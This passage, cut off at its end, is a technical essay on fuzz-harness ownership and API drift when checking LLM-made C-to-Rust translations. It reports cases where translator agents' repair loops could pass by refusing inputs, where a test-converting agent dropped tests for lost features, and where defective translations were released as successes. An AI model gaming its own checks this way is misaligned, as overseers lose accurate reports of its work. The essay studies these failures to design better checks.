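# Fuzz harness ownership and API drift in checking translated Rust libraries

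## What a fuzz harness compares when a C library becomes Rust

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors that C leaves to the programmer, such as reading past the end of a buffer or using memory after freeing it. Much working software is written in C and is expensive to rewrite by hand, so people increasingly use language models to translate it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called TRACTOR to automate this translation. A model can write Rust that compiles but behaves differently from the original C. Translation systems therefore check their output, but *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) found 86 defective translations that the systems' own checks had accepted.

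One common check runs the C and Rust versions on the same machine-generated inputs and compares the results. For a library, this requires a fuzz harness, a small program that turns the generated bytes into library calls and observes the results. The harness can only make calls that the library's interface allows, and the translator (the model, agent, tool or person that produces the Rust) may have changed that interface.

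### The interface of a C library

A C library normally comes with a header, a text file that declares the functions and types other programs may use. Here is the header of a small invented library:

```c
struct kv_pair {
    const char *key;    size_t key_len;
    const char *value;  size_t value_len;  /* value is NULL if there was no '=' */
};
struct kv {
    struct kv_pair *items;
    size_t count;
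};

int  kv_parse(const char *buf, size_t len, struct kv *out);
void kv_free(struct kv *kv);
```

The function `kv_parse` reads `len` bytes starting at `buf`, splits them at semicolons into key=value pairs, and writes the pairs into `out`. It returns 0 on success and −1 only if memory runs out. The input can be any bytes, not just text. The function keeps the pairs in their original order, keeps duplicates, and distinguishes a missing value from an empty one. On the input `a=1;b;c=;a=2` it produces four pairs: `a` with the value `1`, `b` with a NULL value, `c` with a value of length zero, and `a` again with the value `2`. For an empty buffer, it returns 0 and produces no pairs.

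The header describes the library's API (application programming interface), which consists of the functions, types and conventions through which other source code uses the library. Some of those conventions are written only in comments or documentation, or not written down at all. The ABI (application binary interface) is the same interface after compilation. It consists of symbol names, the calling convention (how a call passes its arguments and returns its result) and the layout of structures in memory. A change can break the ABI without breaking the source-level API. If someone swaps the two fields of `struct kv`, every program that uses the library still compiles without an edit, but a program compiled before the swap will read the count as a pointer and probably crash.

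Rust and C code call each other through a foreign function interface, or FFI. According to Rust's *Foreign Function Interface* guide, C can call a Rust function marked `extern "C"`, which selects the C calling convention, and `no_mangle`, which preserves the function's name for the linker. A structure that crosses the boundary needs the attribute `repr(C)` because Rust's default layout may differ from C's. A Rust version of `kv_parse` can therefore look identical to the C version from outside. But the Rust compiler does not verify declarations of foreign functions, so a wrong argument type in the binding can produce wrong results from a correct library. C code can also call an exported Rust function with any parameter values, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's guide *Foreign Function Interface (FFI)* points out, so the function loses some of Rust's usual protection.

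Command-line programs avoid most of this. They read bytes, write bytes and finish with an exit code, and the operating system gives the C and Rust versions the same channels. A tester can therefore run both without knowing anything about their internals. Hassnain compared programs by their standard output, standard error, exit code and any files written. For a library, the comparison used the sequence of results and callbacks (calls the library makes back into its user's code).

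A library also has no single entry point for input. Its user builds typed arguments, calls functions in some order, keeps memory between calls and eventually frees it. Results may be reachable only through pointers. The two versions of `kv_parse` will put their `items` arrays at different addresses, so a harness that compared the raw structures would report a difference on every successful parse that returned at least one pair. The harness has to follow the pointers and compare the data they point to, so someone must first decide which results count as the same.

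### From random bytes to a comparison

Existing tests are a reasonable start, but they rarely define a library's behaviour precisely enough. The image encoding function in *Replacing a C library* (2023) has a floating-point quality parameter, and few test suites would specify the output when even this one parameter is −1, minus infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Fuzzing replaces hand-picked inputs with generated ones, usually many thousands.

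Pure random generation is wasteful because most inputs fail at the first test in the code. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and alters those to make later inputs. The documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer, includes a toy function that crashes only when its input begins with the three characters `HI!`. Guessing three bytes at random would take about 16.8 million tries on average. In the documented run, the last log entry before the crash is for input 1,832. The function tests one character at a time, so an input that begins with `H` reaches a new line of code. The fuzzer saves that input and starts searching for `I` from there.

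Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes. Differential fuzzing looks for disagreement between two implementations, and for a translated library it goes through the following cycle.

1. The fuzzer produces a string of bytes, usually by changing one from its collection (the corpus).
2. The harness decodes the bytes into calls. For `kv_parse` this is nearly trivial, since the function takes bytes anyway. For a library with many functions, *Replacing a C library* treats the input as a little program: some of the bytes choose which function to call and others supply the arguments.
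3. The harness makes the same calls on the C library and on the Rust library.
4. It compares return values, output structures and whatever else a caller could observe. If anything differs, it stops and saves the input.
5. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and the cycle starts again.

For a Rust version that kept the C interface, the whole harness might be this short:

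```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct kv c_out = {0}, rs_out = {0};
    int c_ret  = kv_parse((const char *)data, size, &c_out);
    int rs_ret = rs_kv_parse((const char *)data, size, &rs_out);
    if (c_ret != rs_ret || !same_pairs(&c_out, &rs_out))
        abort();
    kv_free(&c_out);
    rs_kv_free(&rs_out);
    return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer looks for the function named on the first line. The Rust copies have the prefix `rs_` because two functions in one program cannot share a symbol name. The helper `same_pairs`, which is not shown, compares the pairs in order, byte by byte, and treats NULL and empty as different. If it treated them as equal, the harness would still run and report agreement, but it would miss cases where the C and Rust results differ only in that way.

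Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, list four duties of a harness: parse raw bytes into typed arguments, call the library in a meaningful sequence, handle errors without crashing, and release all resources before returning. Their audit of 586 harnesses in production use found 53 quality violations, 45 of which the projects' maintainers have confirmed. Those harnesses tested a single library for crashes. A differential harness can go wrong in more ways, because it must also call a second library correctly and compare the two correctly.

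Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, put the goal of the comparison into a formula. Let *p* be the original program and *p′* the translation. A state *s* holds the inputs, outputs and global variables of the original, and *S* is the set of all such states. The function *M* converts a state of the original into a state of the translation, and *M′* converts one back. The translation is correct if

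∀ *s* ∈ *S* : *p*(*s*) = *M′*( *p′*( *M*(*s*) ) )

The equation means that if we convert any input to its Rust form, run the Rust code, and convert the result back, we should get the same result as the original code produces. In the harness above, *M* and *M′* do almost nothing because both versions take the same C types. A fuzzer tests the equation on a finite sample of states, so a clean run supports the equation but doesn't prove it.

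### Which differences count

The original C library, bugs included, serves as the oracle, which is the testers' term for the source of correct answers. Hassnain counted one mismatch in a translated buffer library as a defect even though the Rust was right and the C was wrong, because the claim under test was that the Rust behaves like the C.

The one large exception is C operations with undefined behaviour (UB), where the language standard imposes no requirement on the result. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* gives writing outside an array and overflowing a signed integer as examples. The same operation can be defined for unsigned integers but undefined for signed ones. If an unsigned 32-bit integer holding 2,000,000,000 is multiplied by 4 and then divided by 4 on a 32-bit platform, the multiplication wraps round, as the standard requires, and the result is 926,258,176.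 A faithful translation has to reproduce that number. If the integer is signed, the multiplication overflows, the behaviour is undefined, and no answer from the Rust could be a mistake.

Svoboda stresses that a program is erroneous only once it enters an undefined state, so the same function can have undefined behaviour on one input and not on another. If a caller passes `kv_parse` a `len` larger than the buffer, the function reads past its end and the result is meaningless. A harness has to avoid such calls, or detect them and ignore their results.

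Hassnain counted a divergence only if the C passed two sanitizers (compiler-inserted checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour) under two compilers, gave the same results at three optimisation levels, and gave the same results whether the compiler treated `char` as signed or unsigned. Hassnain varied the optimisation level because doing so can reveal reads of uninitialised memory that the memory sanitizer does not detect. The rule excluded a crash in one translated version of the Unix tool `uniq`, because the original C adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, which is undefined behaviour in the 2017 edition of C. Excluding the crash seems right for a study that reports defects in other people's software, but someone about to deploy the Rust `uniq` would still want to know about it.

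The C standard leaves some behaviour, such as the size of a `long`, for each compiler to choose and document. This implementation-defined behaviour is less troublesome than UB, and Hassnain treated the choices of the compilers under test as part of what the C code means. The same approach is also reasonable for a translation that targets one platform.

### A natural Rust version, and API drift

A Rust programmer who wanted a key-value parser, and had no C callers to worry about, might well write this:

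```rust
fn parse(s: &str) -> Result<HashMap<String, String>, Error>
```

It takes a piece of text and returns either a map from keys to values or an error. It is shorter than the C declaration and harder to misuse. It also differs from `kv_parse` in four ways:

- The signature is new: one text argument and a `Result` replace a pointer, a length, an output structure and a status code.
- It accepts fewer inputs, because a `&str` must be valid UTF-8 (the standard encoding of Unicode text) and `kv_parse` takes any bytes.
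- It can return an error for edge cases that the C accepts, such as a key with no `=`.
- Its result type loses the order of the pairs, any duplicate keys, and the difference between NULL and empty.

The second and fourth follow from the types alone. According to Rust's *Primitive Type str*, the standard conversion from bytes to text returns an error when the bytes are not UTF-8. A Rust `HashMap` holds one value per key and yields its pairs in arbitrary order, as the Rust textbook chapter *Storing Keys with Associated Values in Hash Maps* (2019) explains. Given `a=1;b;c=;a=2`, the Rust version can report at most three entries, and it must give `b` an ordinary string value, drop it, or refuse the input. Similar changes occur in real translations. The C library libcsv can pass NULL to its user for an unquoted empty field. In a translation that Hassnain tested, the model had given that parameter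 a non-nullable type, so the lines `a,,b` and `a,"",b` became indistinguishable.

API drift is any departure, deliberate or not, of the translated interface from the original in signatures, types, accepted inputs or error behaviour. Some drift is legitimate. Rust's FFI guide, for example, wraps the C function `snappy_uncompress`, which takes two buffers and two lengths and returns a status code, in a Rust function that takes one slice of bytes and returns either a vector or nothing. DARPA wants TRACTOR's output to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer, and a translator probably could not achieve that while keeping every raw pointer. Other drift is careless. The C type `const char *` often means text, and a translator that assumes so in `snappy_uncompress` will write `&str`, which excludes most byte strings.

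Drift can also come from optimising against a check. Most translation systems that use language models have a repair loop, in which the translator revises its Rust in response to failures. In the system that Eniser and colleagues built, the model writes a candidate and fixes compiler errors, and then a differential fuzzer tests the result. The translation succeeds if the fuzzer finds no disagreement in five minutes. Otherwise the system asks for another version, within a budget of five rounds. A loop like this favours any change that stops the failures. Correcting the behaviour stops them, but if the harness skips inputs that the Rust refuses, refusing the failing input also stops them. Such a refusal can arise without anyone intending it, and the signature `parse(s: &str)` would look the same however it came about.

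Eniser and colleagues noted that an incompatible signature can leave *M* and *M′* undefined, but found that this rarely happened. Their prompt told the model to keep the original function names, parameter names and return types, and their samples were at most 598 lines long, so the finding may not apply to whole libraries or to translators that are freer to change signatures. Their harness also generated inputs as Rust values and converted them back for the original program. For `parse`, such a harness would generate only valid UTF-8, so it would never test the byte strings that only the C version accepts.

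The short harness above no longer compiles if `parse` replaces `rs_kv_parse`. Somebody has to write an adapter, which converts between the C and Rust interfaces so that a single harness can call both. The adapter's author must decide what happens when the fuzzer produces the byte 0xFF, which cannot occur in UTF-8. The harness could report a difference, because the C code parsed the input and the Rust code could not. It could replace the byte with valid UTF-8 and compare the results for a different input. Or it could return early and compare nothing. The input is then discarded, and the fuzzer moves on without reporting a failure.

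## Deciding who writes the harness

The owner of a fuzz harness writes it, controls later changes to it and chooses which inputs it runs. Giving all of this to the translator takes the least work, because a model that has just read the C and written the Rust can produce tests in the same session. But it also makes it easiest for one misreading of the C to end up in both the Rust and the tests. For example, a model that mistakes the input of `kv_parse` for text will write a parser for `&str` and test it only on text, so the tests will never include the byte 0xFF, which is not valid in UTF-8.

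### When the translator writes the tests

*Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in RustPrint, a group of language-model agents that translates whole repositories. One agent converts the C project's tests into Rust, and another repairs the translation until the tests pass. The repair agent may edit the code but not the tests, so it can't pass by weakening an assertion. But the agent that converted the tests tended to leave out those for features the translation had lost, so the translation could pass without those features.

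Le-Anh and colleagues swapped tests between RustPrint and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get a fairer score. Another agent copied each test from one translation to the other and adjusted the API calls and data structures. Across eight repositories, Claude Code's translations passed on average about 94% of the tests in their own suites and 66% of those from RustPrint's. For the libfixmath library, the figures were 100% and 45%.

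Self-serving tests are probably not the only cause of the gap. In every repository, RustPrint's translations also did at least as well on Claude Code's tests as on their own, so Claude Code's tests were easier. The agent that moved the tests also wrote adapters, and a badly adapted test could fail on a correct translation. Still, someone who saw only the 100% for libfixmath would have had no reason to look further.

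### A re-test of eleven systems

Hassnain's re-test, published in November 2026, is the broadest evidence on translators' own checks. Hassnain kept 34 of 69 candidate systems, those that use a language model to write or repair the Rust and report a success rate from an automated check. In 25 of the 34, the repair loop runs the translated code on test inputs. These systems revise the code until it passes on those inputs, so passing them is weak evidence that the code handles other inputs correctly. A score on held-out inputs, which the repair loop never ran, is more informative. Six of the 25 systems report one, two of them for only part of their data.

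Eleven of the 34 systems had released both the original C and their own Rust in a form that Hassnain could run, and Hassnain re-tested all eleven. The method was differential testing with scripted inputs rather than coverage-guided fuzzing:

1. Build the C and the released Rust, and run both on the same inputs. Integer arguments took the ends of their range and values next to powers of two, programs ran with single flags and pairs of flags, and libraries received fixed sequences of calls.
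2. Compare every observable output, and keep a difference only if the C is well-defined on that input.
3. Group the differences that have the same cause into one defect, and confirm the cause in the Rust source.
4. Look up what the system's own check recorded for that translation, and whether the check ever ran an exposing input, which is one on which the defective translation visibly differs from the C.

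For step 2, an input counted only if the C code passed the sanitizer, optimisation-level and `char` tests described earlier, with no run failing or timing out. Hassnain also excluded inputs that break a documented precondition, values that the C standard leaves unspecified, callbacks that free memory, and negative numbers passed to certain unsigned conversions in `scanf` and `printf`. These rules removed 15 of the 180 candidate defects. Four more were hangs or build failures, and Hassnain could not confirm a cause for one other.

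That left 160 defects in 126 translations, and all eleven systems had released some of them. Ninety-three were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs for which the C code's behavior is still defined. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the check, as released, never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that exposed a defect.

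The largest group came from VERT, a system that had accepted 48 defective functions. One of its two checks was a model checker, a tool that covers every value in a range instead of sampling. The harness ran the Rust function on the fixed value 12 and allowed the C copy only 0 or 1. In all 21 defective functions that passed this check, the program could never reach the line that should have compared the results. The other check was a fuzzing command that only replayed saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmark programs came with any. Another system, AdaTrans, had a more ordinary gap. None of its fuzzing inputs set *n* to 1, so it counted as solved a program that crashes on that value.

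For three of the remaining five translations, the check ran an input that exposed the bug but examined only part of the result. In a poker program translated by a system called SACTOR, a leftover stub returned true for every card. SACTOR's own test printed the failure but exited with code 0, and the check read only the exit code.

Hassnain did not compare the same check under different owners, so these results don't prove that translators' ownership of their checks caused the misses. The mistakes are ordinary programming errors that an outside evaluator could also make. But they all produce passes, and a team whose translations are passing has little reason to look for them. A translator's own check can also work well. Eniser and colleagues' system, FLOURINE, had rejected all six of its files that Hassnain found to be defective. Its developers had released them as successes anyway, along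 with 14 other files that their log marked as rejected.

The 160 defects don't give a defect rate for C-to-Rust translation, because the re-test covered only the eleven systems whose developers released runnable code, and some released only a fraction of it. SACTOR's release lacks its headline translations, and PtrTrans's includes one project out of 16. The re-test's own harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the system, so the tested code probably contains more than 160 defects.

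A language-model assistant also did much of the triage. It grouped the differences into defects, assigned their classes and decided which to exclude. A human author checked 12 cases by labelling them without seeing the assistant's labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed on two decisions about what to count, and one of those disagreements led to a wrongly excluded defect being restored to the total. I would treat 160 as approximate, because the sample was small and Hassnain wrote three of the exclusion rules after seeing the cases they cover. The finding that all eleven systems released defective translations is much firmer, because every counted defect has an input that reproduces it.

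### Fourteen tests that missed the broken function

*His2Trans* (2026), one of the eleven systems, shows how a choice of tests can hide a defect. It translates C to Rust by looking up guidance from earlier migrations. Its developers excluded each evaluated module from the examples used to translate it, so they had clearly considered the risk of answers leaking into those examples.

Their open-source benchmark has eight libraries, and *His2Trans* passed its tests on all eight, both in the published results and when Hassnain ran the tests again. Hassnain then tested the libraries function by function and found six defects, five of them in a small string library called buffer. The C function `buffer_append_n` takes a buffer, a string and a length, and appends at most that many bytes of the string. The Rust version starts like this:

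```rust
pub fn buffer_append_n(b: &mut buffer_t, data: &[u8], _len: size_t) -> c_int {
    let len = data.len();
```

A Rust slice (`&[u8]`) carries its own length. The translation uses that length and ignores the one the caller passed as `_len`, where the underscore suppresses the compiler's warning about an unused parameter. If a caller asks for one byte of `hello`, the C version appends `h` but the Rust version appends `hello`.

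The buffer project has its own test for `buffer_append_n`, and the released Rust translation fails it. *His2Trans* ran 14 tests of its own instead of the project's, and none of them calls that function. Hassnain gives no reason for the substitution. It may have been innocent, for example if the project's tests were awkward to run against a changed interface.

A fuzz harness would not necessarily have done better. Someone writing one from the Rust signature would see a slice and an apparently redundant length, and might naturally pass `data.len()` for it, which never exposes the defect. The C declaration has a string and a separate number, so someone working from it would be more likely to generate the two independently.

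### Generating the harness from the Rust or from the C

A tool can write the harness instead of a person or the translating model. *Generics-Aware Fuzz Target Generation for Rust Libraries via Structured API Analysis* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called GRAFT. It starts from a Rust library's documentation, works out which functions can supply arguments to which others, and then has a language model write harnesses and correct them using compiler errors. On 13 Rust packages, the harnesses covered about 81% of the API on average, and 96% of them compiled.

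GRAFT is for ordinary fuzzing, where there is no C original to match. If someone used such a tool to check a translation, the translator would have a lot of influence over the harness without editing it. Changing a byte buffer to `&str` would keep invalid UTF-8 out of the tests, as it would with FLOURINE's harness. Dropping a function would remove it from the list of functions to cover, so API coverage could even go up. The tool can easily generate a new harness after each repair, but each one would reflect the translator's latest changes to the interface.

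A harness based on the C code can be written before any Rust exists and reused unchanged across translation attempts. For some libraries, part of the work is already done, since Sheng and colleagues note that Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects with handwritten harnesses. Someone still has to add the calls to the Rust code and the comparison between the two versions. If the translation changed the interface, the harness also needs an adapter, and someone has to decide who writes it.

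Many harnesses of this kind are public, so the translator can often read them. I think this matters less than it would for a list of test cases with expected answers, because the translator can't tell from a fuzz harness which inputs the fuzzer will generate.

Starting from the C code doesn't improve the inputs, though. SACTOR runs the C project's own end-to-end tests against the Rust code through the C interface. Hassnain tested 34 of SACTOR's released translations and found defects in five, all of which SACTOR had accepted. Four of the five differ from the C code only on inputs that the tests don't include.

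### Benchmark authors and outside evaluators

Benchmark authors write tests once and let many translators use them. CRUST-Bench, for example, pairs each of 100 C projects with a Rust interface and a set of tests, and the translator shouldn't be able to change either. However, the tests are public, and once a repair loop uses them to fix a translation, they are no longer an independent check on it.

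A benchmark's expected outputs can also differ from what the C program produces. AdaTrans compared its Rust with recorded expected outputs for each problem. When Hassnain ran the original C programs, they did not produce those outputs for 7 of the 100 problems tested. Three of AdaTrans's nine defective translations matched the recorded outputs instead of the C. Expected outputs should therefore come from running the C.

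*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest separation of roles, in DARPA's TRACTOR programme. Research teams build the translators, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which is independent of those teams, evaluates them. The laboratory writes or selects the C test cases and prepares test vectors that each pair an input with its expected output. It also provides a harness for each library, which loads the compiled C or Rust and calls it through a tool named Cando. The harness can call either because library translations must keep the C symbols and signatures.

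The laboratory released some of the test cases to the teams six months before the evaluation and kept the others hidden. During the evaluation, each translator runs in a container that can read the C source and build files, but not the test vectors, and can write its Rust to a separate storage area. Whenever someone proposes a change to the test corpus, the evaluators run an automatic check that the vectors still match what the C does.

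TRACTOR treats undefined behaviour differently than Hassnain does. Okhravi and colleagues want the Rust to match whatever the compiled C reliably does on the evaluation machine, including undefined behaviour. For now, automated scoring skips the vectors the laboratory marked as involving undefined behaviour.

This takes a lot of work, because each set of test cases contains tens of C programs and the laboratory needs a harness for every library among them. By September 2026 it had released two sets and three larger projects, including a port of libgit2 with about 100,000 lines of code. Okhravi and colleagues don't report what it cost. A company translating one library can't reproduce the whole programme, but it can easily copy the separate storage areas and keep some inputs hidden.

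Hidden tests still miss defects. Schesch and Ernst's system ACTOR translates a DARPA test corpus, apparently this one, and counts a translation as correct if it passes the hidden vectors. Hassnain tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, of which ACTOR had counted 26 as correct. In 14 of those 26, the only fault was in reading numbers. For example, Rust's standard parser rejects ` 12` because of the leading space, but C's `scanf` accepts it. When Hassnain replayed the inputs ACTOR had recorded, they exposed defects only in translations ACTOR had already rejected. The comparison was therefore sound, but the vectors lacked the inputs that would have exposed the other defects.

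The evaluator also has to know which code the harness reaches. Okhravi and colleagues saw one team produce a safe Rust function and an unsafe exported wrapper that was supposed to call it. Instead, the wrapper contained a complete second implementation and never called the safe function. A harness that enters through the C interface would test only the wrapper.

### Giving the job to an adversarial agent

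The harness owners described so far have no particular reason to make the translation fail. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) set up a second agent whose only task is to find failures. Their system, ACToR, is unrelated to the ACTOR that Hassnain re-tested.

ACToR starts with a Rust translation that passes 15 tests. A discriminator agent reads the C and the current Rust, builds a differential fuzzer and adjusts it to the program. It then adds three tests on which the two versions disagree. A translator agent revises the Rust to pass every test so far, and by default the cycle runs ten times. Neither agent can delete tests. The translator may change only the Rust source, and the discriminator only the test cases. After each iteration, the system restores any other file that either agent has altered.

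A validator checks the discriminator's work too, confirming that the new tests run on the C code and that the Rust code fails on them. It also compiles the C code under two configurations and rejects tests that give different results on the two builds, so the discriminator can't win with an input whose result depends on the compiler.

Li and colleagues first tried this on six small command-line programs, using validation tests that the agents had not seen. With their default model, the pass rate rose from 89.2% to 98.2%. They then compared ACToR, on 57 BSD utilities, with a version whose second agent only tried to increase line coverage of the C code. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the coverage version's tests, while the coverage version's translations passed only 58.4% of ACToR's. The comparison is a little unfair, since ACToR keeps tests because some translation failed them, but it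 suggests that an agent looking for differences between the two programs finds many bugs that an agent looking for unexecuted lines would miss. The fuzzer seems to have contributed little. Without it, ACToR scored only two to four percentage points lower on the other versions' tests, so most of the benefit may come from an agent reading the two programs side by side.

ACToR cost $1,634 for the 57 utilities, or about $29 each, and took around two and a half hours per program. The coverage version cost about half as much.

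ACToR doesn't directly support libraries. Li and colleagues explain that equivalence has no precise definition when behaviour depends on the language, especially when a library's interface and types differ between C and Rust. With `kv_parse` and `parse`, for example, a disagreement might come from a badly written adapter instead of the translation. Existing work often relies on human-checked test drivers, one for each language. Li and colleagues leave combining such drivers with their discriminator to future work.

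*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the adversary, an agent called Challenger, choose the interface. Challenger writes a small C program, the Rust interface that the translation must have, a harness, and assertions that encode the expected results. The translator starts work only after automatic checks confirm that the C runs and that the harness compiles against a stub of the interface.

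The Challenger's exercises improve written advice that the translator consults later, rather than judge real translations. For example, one piece of advice was to preserve a C buffer's length and its terminating zero byte. An exercise then showed that copying a whole fixed-size array can expose the zero padding after the text, so the revised advice is to stop at the first zero byte unless the program treats the buffer as raw bytes.

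On CRUST-Bench with GPT-5.4-mini, 69% of projects passed all their tests, compared with 63% when Wang and colleagues removed the adversarial stages. The whole advice mechanism increased token use by about 10%. However, the repair loop apparently ran the same benchmark tests that determined the score, with up to three rounds of repair, so the 69% is not a held-out result. The Challenger's assertions can also be wrong if it misinterprets C. With a real library, the harness can avoid that risk by running the C code.

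For a library check, I would let an adversarial agent add inputs but not control the comparison. A useless input only wastes some computing time, while a wrong comparison can hide a defect or lead the translator to change correct code.

### Who may read, edit and run what

Dividing rights among a translator, a harness owner and a reviewer should work for a single library. The reviewer should be someone who doesn't benefit from a pass, such as the maintainer of a program that will use the Rust library.

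| Item | Translator | Harness owner | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C source and header | Read | Read | Reviewer, before a new round of checks |
| Agreed Rust interface | Read; propose changes | Read; propose changes | Reviewer |
| Translated Rust | Read and edit | Read | No approval needed until release |
| Harness, adapter, build files and run scripts | Read and run | Read, edit and run | Reviewer |
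| Inputs for the repair loop | Read and run | Read, add and run | Owner for additions, reviewer for removals |
| Held-out inputs | No access | Read, add and run | Owner for additions, reviewer for removals |

On a small team, the harness owner and the reviewer can be the same person. The owner can also use a language model to write the harness, preferably in a fresh session that contains the C header and the agreed interface but not the translated function bodies. An adversarial agent may read everything except the held-out inputs, and may add inputs for the repair loop.

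It is debatable whether the translator should read the harness. A translator that can read it can see which inputs the harness discards, and a long repair loop may end up exploiting that. But a failure is much harder to fix if the translator can't see how the harness called the library. I would let the translator read the harness and have the harness count the inputs it discards, so that the reviewer notices if the number rises after a repair. If the owner prefers to keep the harness secret, the translator should at least get the failing input and both results.

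File permissions alone may not enforce these rights. ACToR restores forbidden files only after an iteration ends, so an agent could still change one during the iteration. The run that decides the result should use a clean copy of the harness, stored outside any directory that the translator can write to. The owner should also record a hash of the Rust code that passed and release exactly that version, which would have prevented FLOURINE's mix-up.

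When someone proposes a change to the harness or adapter, the owner should first run the new harness with the C library on both sides. Any difference it reports comes from a fault in the harness or from inconsistent results in the C library. The owner then replays the saved inputs through the old and new harnesses. If the new harness discards an input whose results the old one compared, the reviewer needs a reason before approving the change.

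A held-out input also stops being held out once the translator has used its failure to repair the Rust, so the harness owner has to generate new inputs for the next score.

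## Recognising changed signatures and restructured types

Safe Rust is the part of the language in which the compiler guarantees memory safety. A function in safe Rust can hold a raw C-style pointer but can't read or write through it, so a translator can't make `kv_parse` safe and keep `const char *buf` as it is. It has to choose another type, or keep the C signature on a thin unsafe wrapper around a safe function. Either way, some code has to convert between the two interfaces, and the harness owner has to find out what the conversion loses.

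### One C pointer, several Rust types

Chen, Coughlin and Bond (2026), in *&INATOR*, list six plausible Rust types for a C parameter of type `T *`:

| Rust type | What the function receives |
|---|---|
| `T` | One value, copied or moved into the function |
| `&T` | A reference to one value, normally read-only |
| `&[T]` | A reference to an array, together with its length |
| `Vec<T>` | Ownership of an array that can grow |
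| `Box<T>` | Ownership of one value on the heap |
| `Rc<RefCell<T>>` | A share in a value that has several owners and that any of them can change |

A C pointer parameter can also become `&mut T`, a reference that allows changes, and the C declaration doesn't settle which Rust type is right. In the paper's example, a function called `replace` takes an `int *` and writes a new number through it. The type `&mut i32` fits, but with `i32` or `&i32` the caller could never get the new number. Another function in the same program, `replace_first`, changes the first element of a linked list. Its list parameter has to be the read-only `&Node`, because the main program is holding a reference into the list when it makes the call. The links inside the list then need `RefCell` to permit the change. So the right type for a parameter can depend on the caller's code, which is usually outside the library.

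Other translators analyse how the C code uses pointers. The Crown tool in *Ownership guided C to Rust translation* (2023) works out whether a pointer owns its memory, whether the program writes through it and whether it points to an array. Rustine, the system in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), adds `const` to C parameters that a function never modifies, to steer the language model towards `&T` instead of `&mut T`.

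Language models can also produce different types and field names from the same C code. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) translated five C codebases with four models, all now old. In libcsv, the field `unsigned char *entry_buf` points to a plain byte array that the code resizes. GPT-4o turned the field into a `Vec<u8>`, while the other three models left it as a raw pointer. Separate requests to a single model sometimes produced different field names for the same structure, so RustAssure translates each structure once and reuses the result.

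In the user study *Translating C To Rust* (2024), human participants also replaced C pointers with a range of Rust types, some subtly different from the original. In ten cases they later refined or changed their first choice. An adapter may therefore need several revisions as a translation matures, and each revision could lose something.

### When the harness stops and when it keeps running

How a changed interface affects an unchanged harness depends on how the harness calls the Rust code. If the harness is written in Rust and calls the function directly, the compiler checks the type of every argument and result. If it calls an exported symbol in a compiled library, as the TRACTOR harnesses that Okhravi and colleagues describe do, the linker matches only the symbol's name and does not check types.

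| Change in the Rust | Harness in Rust, direct call | C harness, exported symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Function dropped or merged into another | Does not compile | Does not link |
| Pointer and length merged into a slice | Does not compile | Runs, but Rust doesn't guarantee how a slice crosses the C boundary |
| Output parameter turned into a return value | Does not compile | Runs or crashes, and the output structure stays unfilled |
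| Integer made narrower | Does not compile | Runs, but the missing upper bits can hold garbage |
| Nullable pointer made non-nullable | Does not compile | Runs, but a NULL causes undefined behaviour in the Rust |
| Structure field removed | Does not compile if the harness uses the field | Runs, but can read later fields from the wrong place |
| Structure field made private | Does not compile if the harness uses the field | Runs as before |
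| Callback replaced by a returned list | Does not compile | Runs or crashes, and the callback never fires |

The right-hand column applies when the translator still exports any surviving function under its C name. An ordinary Rust function has no symbol with that name, so linking usually fails whatever else has changed.

A build failure is the better outcome because someone has to fix it. But the fix is usually a cast or conversion to get the harness running again, and a careless one can erase the difference that caused the error.

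Sometimes nobody writes the conversion, and the check never runs. Bai and Palit ran FLOURINE's differential fuzzer on 20 defective functions that RustAssure had found. The fuzzer detected one. The other 19 didn't run to completion, and Bai and Palit attributed 14 of these failures to argument types that the fuzzer doesn't support. For example, it accepts an `Option` that holds an owned value but not one that holds a reference. It also assumes that a Rust structure has the same field names as the C one. Bai and Palit were promoting a rival tool and wrote the fuzzer's type descriptions by hand, so FLOURINE's developers might have got more of the functions to run. The result still indicates how easily a type change can stop a harness from working.

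The interface can also change after the checks have passed. The system in *ENCRUST* (2026) first splits each translated function into a safe inner function and a wrapper for existing callers. It later removes the wrappers and gives every exported symbol a safe Rust signature, which breaks any harness that depends on the wrappers. The harness owner can keep the wrappers as adapters, but should still rerun the harness on the final code, because ENCRUST rewrites the calls between functions when it removes the wrappers. As a last resort, it derives the conversion for a call from the two types alone, which can't show, for instance, whether a number is an array's size or a limit.

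### Lengths and null pointers

Merging a pointer and a length into a slice is harmless for `kv_parse`, where `len` is the number of bytes available at `buf`, but it caused a problem for `buffer_append_n` in *His2Trans*, where the length is a limit that can be smaller than the string. The harness owner can check whether a C caller may pass a length that differs from the amount of data. If so, the Rust function needs the length as well as the slice, and the harness should generate the two independently.

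Null pointers cause more trouble because C programmers often give NULL a meaning of its own. With `CSV_EMPTY_IS_NULL` set, for example, libcsv passes its callback NULL for the empty field in `a,,b` but a pointer to an empty string for the quoted empty field in `a,"",b`.

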